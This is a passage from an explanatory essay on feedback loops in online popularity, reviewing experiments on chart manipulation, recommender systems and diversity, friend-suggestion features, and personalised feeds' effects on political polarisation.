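The outcome changes if attraction rises faster than popularity. Suppose each song's chance is proportional to the square of its downloads, so that a 2 to 1 lead gives A a 4/5 chance of the next download. One song then eventually takes every new download. To see why, imagine that each song collects downloads independently, and that a song with n downloads waits a random time, averaging 1/n², for the next one. This gives the same odds as the urn. The average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, so each song would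 collect infinitely many downloads in a finite time. One song reaches that point first, when the other still has a finite number. With proportional attraction, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so neither song reaches that point and both keep gaining. Attraction also rose faster than popularity in Cho and Roy's model of web search, where visits rose with popularity to the power of 9/4.

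Music Lab looks more like the proportional urn, since inequality levelled off in every world well before one song had all the downloads. An urn with 48 equally appealing songs would on average settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.49, which is within the range for the worlds with a chart. The match may be a coincidence, because the Music Lab songs were not equally appealing and each of those worlds had only about 1,000 downloads.

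### False charts and stray votes

Music Lab's charts showed real counts. Salganik and Watts then tested a false chart in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. They inverted the true ranking, so that the most popular songs appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false chart also led people to download fewer songs overall, presumably because it sent them to songs they didn't like.

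A single false up-vote can also have a lasting effect. For *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave each of 101,281 comments one up-vote, one down-vote or, as a control, no vote. Users then viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*. The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to give it a favourable rating, MIT News reported, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. False down-votes had little lasting effect, because some users followed them but others responded by voting the comment up, which cancelled them out.

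*Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor's (2013) summary on his own website, reports that false up-votes worked at least partly by changing how people judged comments, because the proportion of up-votes changed within the same groups of users. The false votes also made people vote more, but Muchnik and colleagues found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter, such as more good-natured people. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

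Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments and found a different pattern. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but did not clearly raise a comment's score. A down-vote lowered a post's score by 5% and a comment's by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen.

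One likely reason for the difference is that the sites order comments differently. On the site in the earlier experiment, scores did not affect the order, so a false vote could influence later voters only through the score they saw. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a comment with an early down-vote may sink too low for many people to see it and correct the score. Glenski and Weninger did not test this explanation. Their averages are also sensitive to the few posts and comments that get enormous scores. The average score of up-voted comments did not rise significantly, but a comparison of the logarithms of the scores, which excludes comments at zero or below, did show a rise.

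The best evidence that crowds can correct a false ranking comes from an experiment with paying customers. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) worked with a telecommunications company that rented films through its customers' televisions. For 24 weeks from July 2012, the company offered a menu of the most popular recent films and randomly changed their order and the number of "likes" shown for them. From this menu, 22,043 users rented films at $1.30 to $5.20 each. Moving a film up one place raised its weekly sales by about 4%. But a film that the company had moved up got 16% fewer sales and 33% fewer likes than a film that had earned the same place, and a film it had moved down got 28% more sales and 30% more likes. The manipulated films returned fairly quickly to the places they had earned.

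Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggested that customers already knew something about the films, whereas nobody had heard of the Music Lab bands. Their data support this, since moving a film by one place had an 84% smaller effect for the quarter of films with the most votes on the film website IMDb than for the rest. But people also had to pay for the films, unlike in Music Lab, and the experiment didn't test how much the price contributed. Godinho de Matos and colleagues also made the earlier evidence look closer to their own than it was, by writing that all the songs in the inverted chart tended to return to their true rank when most did not.

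A sociological article, *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, offers a general explanation for such recoveries. Many people may choose the most popular option while a substantial number resist and choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too.

In the urn model, a few listeners who ignore the chart can correct an early lead, but slowly. Suppose two songs, A and B, attract downloads in proportion to their popularity, except that one listener in ten ignores the counts and tosses a coin. If A leads by 70 to 30 after 100 downloads, its share will fall on average to 60% by 100,000 downloads, and eventually to 50%. If the independent listeners instead choose A 60% of the time, A's share moves towards 60%, whichever song led at first. But if attraction rises with the square of popularity,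 the leader can keep nearly all the downloads. A small number of independent choices can therefore keep a chart tied to people's tastes in the long run only if the chart's pull is not too strong, and most songs and news stories lose their audience long before then.

### Wider for each person, narrower for everyone

Unlike a chart, a recommender can show each person a different list, but it can still concentrate sales on fewer products. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed that this can happen even when a recommender introduces each person to new products, if it introduces everyone to the same ones.

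Suppose four listeners each play ten songs a week. Without a recommender, each plays only their favourite artist, and all four favourites are different. A recommender then suggests a fifth artist, E, to all of them, and each gives half their plays to E.

| | Without the recommender | With the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Artists played by each listener | 1 | 2 |
| Artists that any two listeners have in common | 0 | 1 |
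| Largest artist's share of all plays | 25% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient across the five artists | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Artists played by anyone | 4 | 5 |

Each listener's range has doubled, but half of all plays now go to one artist. Wider individual choice combined with narrower collective choice is sometimes called the diversity paradox. The result depends on the measure, however, since the last row shows that the number of different artists people play has gone up.

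Field experiments on recommendation systems have found opposite effects in different settings. Lee and Hosanagar (2018) ran a randomised experiment on a retailer's website to test collaborative filtering, a common method that recommends items to people based on what customers with overlapping choices bought or viewed. It made each person's purchases more diverse but reduced diversity across all customers, according to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025). Holtz and colleagues (2020) tested podcast recommendations on Spotify and found that personalised ones narrowed what each person listened to, while listeners as a group spread out over more podcasts.

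The two experiments used different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none at all, whereas Spotify's control group was recommended podcasts popular with others of their age and sex. Replacing a popularity list with personal suggestions will tend to spread listeners out, and a list matched to one person's tastes may well be narrower than a list of general hits. The same company could therefore see Lee and Hosanagar's result when it adds a recommender and Spotify's result when it makes its recommendations more personal.

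### What two years of simulated shopping add

Field experiments on platforms are usually short, and companies decide which ones take place. To follow the feedback loop for longer, Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of shopping by 2,191 people, starting from real Amazon purchase records that these people had volunteered. The recommender retrained every month. Different runs used different adoption rates, from 0 to 1. The adoption rate is the probability that a simulated shopper picked from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently.

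Most of the algorithms produced the paradox. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, people spread their own purchases more evenly over the items they bought, while total purchases became more concentrated. The size of the effect varied greatly. LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, sent all its recommended purchases to the 20 most popular items and made shoppers' purchase histories up to 110% more similar. NeuMF, a neural network that predicts how well each item suits each shopper, made their histories up to 33% less similar, and collective diversity was about the same whether everyone or no one followed its recommendations. NeuMF also predicted real purchases most accurately, so accuracy did not require concentration here. The lightest buyers hardly changed under either algorithm, perhaps because the algorithms had too little data about them.

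*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a follow-up by most of the same team, added listening records from the music site Last.fm and tested a partly different set of algorithms. On the Amazon data, an algorithm called SpectralCF raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody used it to 0.95 when everybody did. In a preliminary test, its recommendations had covered less than 2% of the items, compared with about 61% for ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items often bought or played by the same people. ItemKNN also concentrated demand much less. On Last.fm, which had far more items per user and less overlap between people's histories, collective concentration changed little under any of the algorithms. With ItemKNN, individual and collective diversity on Last.fm were both higher when everyone followed the recommendations.

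*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, the follow-up, mainly claims that individual diversity fell from month to month within each run, and attributes the decline to the feedback loop. At the end of the two years, individual diversity was generally higher in runs where people used the recommender more, but because it had fallen within each run, the follow-up calls this apparent gain "illusory".

This goes too far. Individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, when nobody followed a recommendation, so the decline cannot be attributed to the recommender. The simulated people were already inclined to repeat themselves, since 40% of the items they considered when choosing independently were their own past favourites and another 40% were items popular with everyone. The recommender's effect is the difference between runs with and without it, and that difference is still a gain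 in most cases.

The gain in individual diversity may not mean that people explored more, because both papers measure it with a Gini coefficient over the items each person has already consumed. This shows how evenly the person's plays or purchases are spread, but not how many different items there are. Someone who plays one artist ten times scores 0, the same as someone who plays ten artists once each. If the first person then tries a second artist once, the coefficient rises to 0.41, which looks like a loss of diversity. In the four-listener example, each person's range doubled, but this measure would show no change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* acknowledges part of the problem, noting that under SpectralCF the Last.fm listeners mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. The 2025 simulation also counted product categories, such as vitamins, so it would miss a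 shift of all demand to a single brand of vitamins.

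## Friend suggestions and the social graph, from 2008

Recommenders also suggest friends. Accepting a suggestion adds a tie to the social graph, which the software uses to make its next suggestions. This feedback loop gives some support to Dyson's claim that a successful social network is the social graph. Several years before Dyson's essay, a sociologist made a more careful version of the argument.

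### A theory built into software

In *The Performativity of Networks* (draft 2011, published 2015), Healy argued that the theory of social networks changes what it studies, much as option-pricing theory did. The theory holds that friends of friends tend to become friends. Sociologists call this triadic closure because a new tie between two people who share a contact completes a triangle (*Local network growth*, 2026). One of Healy's simpler examples is Facebook's "People You May Know", a list of suggested friends based on the company's data about who knows whom. The list encourages people to complete triangles, which the theory predicts they would do anyway. A "complacent analyst" who later runs standard tests on Facebook data will find the theory confirmed, and will trust the result more because the dataset is so large.

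Healy also expected the suggestions to increase homophily, people's tendency to have ties with others like themselves. But they could eventually reduce it, a counterperformative effect. If everyone in a user's network is alike, the site may become dull, and its developers may start recommending things from outside the user's circle.

*The Engineers of Human Sociality* (2011), a blog post about the draft, argued that network theories are easier to put into practice than financial ones. A pricing formula takes hold only if traders find it in their interest to act on it, whereas the owners of a social network can write their theory into the code. Triadic closure would then be "hard to avoid" in the recorded network, even if friends of friends had no special tendency to become friends.

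This is true of the recorded network almost by definition. It is harder to establish how many ties exist only because the software suggested them, and whether the suggestions change anything outside that network.

### Suggestions among five people

Suppose Ana knows Ben and Carla. Ben and Carla both know Dev, and Carla also knows Ella. There are no other ties. A friend-of-friend algorithm finds suggestions for Ana in three steps:

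1. It lists Ana's contacts, Ben and Carla.
2. It lists their contacts and removes Ana and anyone Ana already knows, which leaves Dev and Ella.
3. It ranks the candidates. Dev shares two contacts with Ana and Ella shares one, so Dev comes first.

Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, model such algorithms as a two-step random walk. From Ana, the walk goes to Ben or Carla with equal probability, then to one of that person's contacts at random. It ends at Dev with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12 and at Ella with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Otherwise it returns to Ana. Dev is therefore two and a half times as likely to be suggested as Ella.

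If Ana accepts Dev, the new tie completes two triangles, one with Ben and one with Carla. Before, the network had six chains in which one person linked two others, and the two people at the ends were never friends. Now it has ten such chains, and the ends are friends in six of them. One accepted suggestion has raised a standard measure of closure from 0 to 60%. If Ben then accepts a suggestion to add Carla, Ella becomes a friend of a friend, and the algorithm can suggest Ella to him too.

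An analyst who sees only the final network cannot tell whether Ana and Dev were old friends, met through Ben, or connected because the software suggested it. One way to find out is to look at what happened when a site started making suggestions.

### The launch of "People You May Know"

Facebook launched its friend suggestion feature on 26 March 2008. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, studied the feature's effect using data other researchers had collected from users in Facebook's New Orleans network. They used a regression discontinuity design, fitting one curve to the daily number of new ties before the launch and another to the number afterwards, then measuring the gap between the curves at the launch date. If nothing else changed at that moment, the gap is the effect of the feature.

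Before the launch of friend suggestions, users formed an average of 314 ties a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimate that the launch added 201 to 319 a day, an increase of 64% to 102%, depending on how heavily they smoothed the data. Their summary, that the feature nearly doubled the number of new ties, fits the upper part of this range. The launch also raised the average number of triangles each new tie completed by 3.85, or 63.8%, from about six.

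The design works best when an arbitrary line separates people who are otherwise alike, such as students who scored just above and just below a pass mark. Here the line is a date, so anything else that changed on the site that day would look like an effect of the suggestions. Each day's figures also tend to resemble the previous day's, so the usual calculations understate the uncertainty in the estimates. The data covered only about half of the network's users, and many ties had no date. But when Malik and Pfeffer tried other days as the launch date, the number of triangles per tie showed a break only for dates in the week around the real launch.

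Even a well-measured jump doesn't show that Facebook created new relationships. Malik and Pfeffer cite an earlier analysis of the same data by Zignani and others, which found that 60% of the additional ties had been possible for more than six months. Many of these people may have been old acquaintances who hadn't yet found each other on the site. In that case, the suggestions made Facebook a more complete model of existing friendships, the role Dyson said such networks had outgrown.

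### Why popular accounts gained most

On Twitter, users can follow an account without its owner's consent, so follower counts vary far more than friend counts do. Twitter introduced its own suggestions, "Who to Follow", over about a week from 30 July 2010. Su and colleagues compared the four weeks before with the four weeks after. New ties rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day, and Twitter released no other major product at the time. Accounts of every size gained followers faster, but the growth rate rose by about 50% for accounts with more than 100,000 followers and by only about 15% for those with fewer than 10,000.

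The reason doesn't seem to be that the algorithm recommended famous accounts disproportionately often. Su and colleagues proved that on a random network, the two-step walk recommends each account roughly in proportion to its number of followers, because the walk can reach an account through any of its followers. They no longer had data on the suggestions Twitter made in 2010, but in data from October 2015, the most popular accounts received somewhat fewer recommendations per follower than others.

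They explained this partly by how fast accounts were already growing. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, while those with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3%. If the recommender adds 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large account's growth rate rises by half, to 0.15%, while the small one's rises by only a sixth, to 0.35%. More generally, if an account with x followers would naturally gain g(x) followers a day and the recommender adds cx, its growth is multiplied by 1 + cx/g(x). This multiplier is larger for popular accounts whenever natural growth rises less than proportionally with follower count. Users also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion, perhaps because they recognised the names.

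Su and colleagues call the result "rich get richer", but the largest accounts still had the lowest percentage growth after the launch. The recommender only narrowed the small accounts' advantage in growth rate. It also raised the share of new ties going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers from 25% to 29%. Because popular people seldom follow their followers back, the share of new ties that eventually became mutual fell from 38% to 36%.

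The suggestions had a modest effect on the share of new ties that closed at least one triangle, which rose from 72% to 75%, and a larger effect on the median number of triangles that a new tie closed, which rose from five to seven. Most new ties already closed triangles before Twitter suggested anyone. Su and colleagues cautioned that some of the additional ties would have formed later anyway, and that without an algorithm people might have relied on general lists of recommended accounts, which could favour popular accounts even more.

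In June 2024 Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, introduced starter packs, lists of accounts that any user can put together without an algorithm and others can follow all at once. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) cites an estimate that starter packs produced up to 43% of daily new follows at their peak. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025), which gathered about 335,000 packs, found that they mostly benefited the accounts on the lists and might reinforce the tendency of popular accounts to gain more followers. Removing the algorithm would therefore not necessarily make attention more equal.

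### Changing the suggestions at random

Companies can avoid the problems of a before-and-after comparison by randomly giving users different suggestions. LinkedIn, a professional network, did this in 2015 and 2019 with more than 20 million members, who formed about 2 billion new ties. The experiments tested a well-known 1973 sociological theory that people are more likely to find work through acquaintances (weak ties) than through close friends, because close friends tend to know about the same vacancies as the job seeker.

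Some versions of LinkedIn's algorithm led members to form more weak ties than others did. The researchers then looked for cases in which a member joined a contact's company at least a year after the contact was working there and at least a year after the two had connected. A new tie was most likely to lead to a job if it was moderately weak. The likelihood rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. Anyone relying on simple correlations in LinkedIn's ordinary records would have wrongly concluded that strong ties helped more.

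The chance that any one tie led to a job was well under 1%, and the records don't show whether the contact mentioned the vacancy or helped in some other way. But LinkedIn assigned the algorithms at random, so the results are good evidence that its choice of suggestions affected where some people worked. This effect extended beyond the network, and members could hardly have noticed it.

Friend suggestions do not always make networks more closed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *People You May Know*, ran a randomised experiment on the video app Kwai and found that friend recommendations made users' personal networks larger, denser and more diverse, with effects that accumulated over time. Density and diversity can rise together, for example when someone whose only contacts are two colleagues who don't know each other adds three cousins who do. The share of pairs who know each other goes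 up, and the network now includes family as well as work. Ties also became more reciprocal on Kwai but less reciprocal on Twitter, possibly because Twitter's suggestions led people to celebrities, who rarely follow back.

A site can also influence who connects without changing whom it suggests. *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation* (Sun and Taylor, 2019) reports an experiment, run with a large social network, on more than 50 million pairs of users. When one user looked at another's profile, the site randomly showed or hid each thing they had in common, such as a hometown, school or employer. Showing these things made friendships more likely, especially between people who had little in common, for whom the increase was 7.1% to 10.3%. But fewer than one in a thousand profile views led to a friendship. A 10% increase on that rate adds at most one friendship per 10,000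 views, which changes very few decisions, though it matters to a company with billions of views.

### How much a shared contact matters

None of these experiments isolates the tendency that Healy's argument depends on. Friends of friends often live near each other and have similar interests, so they might become friends without caring about the contact they share. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, separated these causes on X, as Twitter is now called. *The invisible handshake* (2025), their own summary, describes the procedure:

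1. The researchers created accounts that looked human and followed ordinary users, some of whom followed back.
2. They then found people who followed one of those users but had no other connection to the researchers' account.
3. For a random half of the comparison, they kept the tie between their account and the user. For the other half, they removed it by briefly blocking and unblocking the user.
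4. Their account followed each of the people from step 2, and they recorded who followed back.

People who could see that they shared a contact with the account were 35% more likely to follow it back. The effect was larger when they had interacted more with the shared contact. The accounts were otherwise the same, so a mutual friend must matter in itself, not only as a sign of shared interests. But the increase was much smaller than earlier observational studies had implied, so much of the closure in real networks probably has other causes.

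This supports both part of the theory that platforms have built into their software and Healy's warning about testing that theory on the platforms' data. People do tend to close triangles, but counting triangles exaggerates the tendency. The experiment doesn't show what people would do without a platform, because they learned about the shared contact from a line that X displays on profiles. Groups can also arrange introductions, as software does. *Engineering Social Networks* (2026), a study of randomly assigned student groups, distinguishes two ways a group creates ties: it can bring two members together directly, or give them mutual contacts who then draw them together.

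### From Facebook friends to evenings out

The most ambitious attempt to trace online ties into life offline starts from a dispute between Google and Facebook. New Facebook users could import their email contacts and connect with those who were already members. In November 2010 Google stopped them from importing Gmail contacts automatically, because Facebook would not share its own data in return. Yahoo and Hotmail users could still import theirs. This difference lasted until April 2012, when Facebook replaced the import tool with algorithmic suggestions.

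Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *Socializing Alone*, treated the dispute as a natural experiment on American counties. While it lasted, two new users were less likely to connect if both had Gmail. If Gmail was popular both in a county and in socially dissimilar counties, the county's new users would find it harder to connect with people in those dissimilar counties, so more of their ties would be with people in similar ones. If Gmail was instead popular in the similar counties, the effect would be the reverse. Enikolopov and colleagues measured similarity by income, education, race, politics and other characteristics, and defined a county's "online homophily" as its average similarity to the counties where its residents had Facebook friends.

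The dispute had no clear effect on how many ties people had, but it changed where those ties led, and the difference was still visible in 2016 and 2020. This helps answer the objection that suggestions only speed up ties that would have formed anyway, because eight years after the dispute ended, people had not fully made up for the connections they missed.

Enikolopov and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in online homophily increased visits to Facebook by about 66% and reduced visits to bars and restaurants, measured with 2019 phone location data, by about 25%. The dispute itself caused smaller changes, because a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure to it raised online homophily by about 0.31 standard deviations, which implies about 8% fewer visits to bars and restaurants. Attendance at live sports events also fell, while visits to gyms and similar places rose.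 Two residents of the same county became less likely to vote for the same party, although people did not become more strongly partisan.

These estimates depend on a long chain of inference. Enikolopov and colleagues had no record of which email service each person used, so they inferred each service's local popularity from Google searches. They also compared counties, so they could not check whether the people whose online friends became more similar were the ones who went out less. And their method assumes that the dispute affected restaurants only by changing the similarity of people's Facebook ties. The popularity of email services before November 2010 did not predict the same outcomes, which supports their interpretation. They also report that online homophily reduced local ties between richer and poorer people, but the measure of those ties comes from Facebook friendships, so it may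 describe the site better than the community, which is the sort of confusion Healy warned about.

Dyson's sentence about the social graph also confuses the recorded network with people's relationships, but as a matter of principle. The studies support the narrower claim that platforms add ties and influence which possible ties form. LinkedIn's experiments show that this can affect people's working lives. But people bring their own habits to the site and turn down most of the ties it suggests. On Twitter, 72% of new ties were closing triangles before "Who to Follow" existed. That figure doesn't measure habit alone, since Twitter already let people see whom their friends followed, and nobody has measured how much this contributed.

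## Personalised feeds and political attitudes, from 2011

Friend suggestions affect whose posts can reach a person. The feed, the list of posts or videos a site shows each user, determines which of those posts the person is likely to see. Early social media feeds showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Recommenders later reordered them based on each user's past behaviour and often added posts from strangers. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalisation was changing what people read and how they think.

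Applied to politics, the argument describes a loop:

1. A user clicks on posts that suit their politics.
2. The recommender takes the clicks as a sign of what the user wants and shows more of the same, leaving less room for other views.
3. The narrower selection changes the user's own views.
4. The changed views lead to more one-sided clicks, and the loop starts again.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, call a loop of this kind a major hypothesis about how feeds polarise people. Any step in the loop can fail. A feed might become one-sided without changing anybody's mind, for instance, because people get most of their opinions elsewhere. It might also change people's minds by pushing everyone in the same direction, without narrowing what they see.

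Polarisation can mean that opinions on an issue move towards the extremes. It can also mean that people come to dislike the other party more, which political scientists call affective polarisation. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Who makes the feed one-sided?

People choose their friends and the pages they follow, so a feed can be one-sided even without algorithmic ranking. In 2015 Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, tried to separate the effects of choice and ranking by comparing the news that users' friends shared, the news that appeared in users' feeds and the news that users clicked on. They concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking did. But the study covered only users who stated a political leaning on Facebook. Nyhan,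 Settle and colleagues (2023) describe these users as a small minority in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

Nyhan and colleagues had data on all active adult Facebook users in the US in the summer of 2020. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's political leaning, and each page or group was given the average leaning of its audience. The median user received 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But political posts and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so most of the like-minded content was not openly political. These figures describe the feed as a whole and don't show how much of the imbalance the algorithm caused.

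Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to answer that question for YouTube. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom had watched mostly far-right political channels, and used automated accounts to replay them:

1. Four bots watched the same 60 videos that one of these people had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot.
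2. One bot continued with the next 60 videos in the person's history.
3. The other three ignored the person's choices. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.
4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were.

On average, the bots that followed the recommender's suggestions ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the person had chosen, the opposite of what would be expected if the recommender drew people towards the extremes. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

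This is good evidence that YouTube was not leading passive viewers to extreme videos after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about viewers who choose what to watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between a person's viewing and that of the bots that followed recommendations to the person's own preference, but the person also had recommendations on the screen. Suppose a list of 30 videos contains two far-right ones. A person who wants them will find them, whereas a bot that picks at random will usually miss them. The recommender has then made it easier to choose partisan videos, even though its average recommendation is moderate. The experiment also cannot show whether earlier recommendations helped to form the person's tastes.

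Studies of Twitter found more narrowing, but only for some users. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the algorithm amplified posts by far-left friends by about 22% for 51 far-left participants (margin of error 5% to 43%). *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found a political tilt instead of narrowing. It compared personalised feeds with those of a random group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

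The algorithm also selected posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in a chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. (A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies, here from post to post and in the experiments below from person to person.) News may be an exception. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that Twitter's algorithm showed people less news than the chronological timeline did, and that the news it did show may have been more moderate.

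The loop also depends on people engaging with what they agree with, and often they don't. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* suggests that Democrats on X reply to posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts. No experiment has yet tested this explanation. If it is right, the feedback loop works as Pariser feared, but it fills the feed with posts from opponents instead of allies.

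### Three months with a different Facebook feed

The best-known tests of whether feeds change attitudes took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block the results, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis.

Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users who agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, or 92 posts on a typical day instead of 143. The share from sources with opposing views rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the rest of the difference went to sources with no clear leaning. The treated users also saw slightly less uncivil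 content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation.

The treated users' attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. They also found no effects in the particular groups they examined, such as people with more extreme views or less political knowledge. But when treated users saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to react to it, comment on it or share it. The experiment therefore supports Pariser's claim that people prefer agreeable content, but does not support his claim that this content affects their views.

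A companion experiment led by Andrew Guess replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones over the same three months. This also greatly changed what people saw, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the policy school at Guess's university. People saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. Again, polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

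The result for untrustworthy content later became controversial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March.

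Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of what people saw in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed alone, a rough calculation puts the gap without them at about 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the fall began only on 3 November, almost halfway through the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

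Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. The criticism is that readers did not know the system had changed during the study. This affects the conclusion about misinformation more than the one about attitudes, since Bagchi and colleagues did not find any change in attitudes that the experiment had missed. But for about half of the experiment, the chronological feed was being compared with a version of Facebook's feed that contained unusually little misinformation. The finding that switching to the chronological feed did not change attitudes may not hold when the comparison is with Facebook's ordinary feed.

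### Adding partisan videos, removing hostile posts

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because increasing it would have raised ethical problems, and they warned that an increase might have a larger effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested an increase on a smaller scale. They built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In three of these, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four options. A balanced recommender offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not.

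The slanted recommender raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. The 12-point rise is about what would be expected if people chose videos at random. The recommender had little effect on attitudes, and most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in an experiment on the minimum wage, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

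The fourth experiment instead tested the "rabbit hole" idea, that a recommender offers ever more extreme versions of what a person already watches. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had accused YouTube of this in 2018. Liu and colleagues showed some people videos about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, and showed others videos that stayed at the same level. The increase made no detectable difference. Moderates' opinions did depend slightly on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the experiment could detect persuasion when it occurred.

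These experiments tested a weak treatment. The recommenders' suggestions differed by only one video in four, and people watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for an experiment on persuasion but very short compared with years of using YouTube.

Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by content instead of by author, and had more effect. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded. The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

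After three days without changes, the extension altered treated users' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, compared with their control groups, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

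Piccardi and colleagues compared the size of these effects to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted beyond that. Effects on anger and sadness were clear in short surveys within the feed but had disappeared by the final survey.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method for much longer. Their extension changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five algorithms, including three they had chosen through a competition. One replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Another moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down.

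Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. An effect this small is close to the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues' experiment could have detected. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The algorithms slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but slightly increased it on X.

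The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect. The sample also shrank considerably, to 3,739 responses in the last survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

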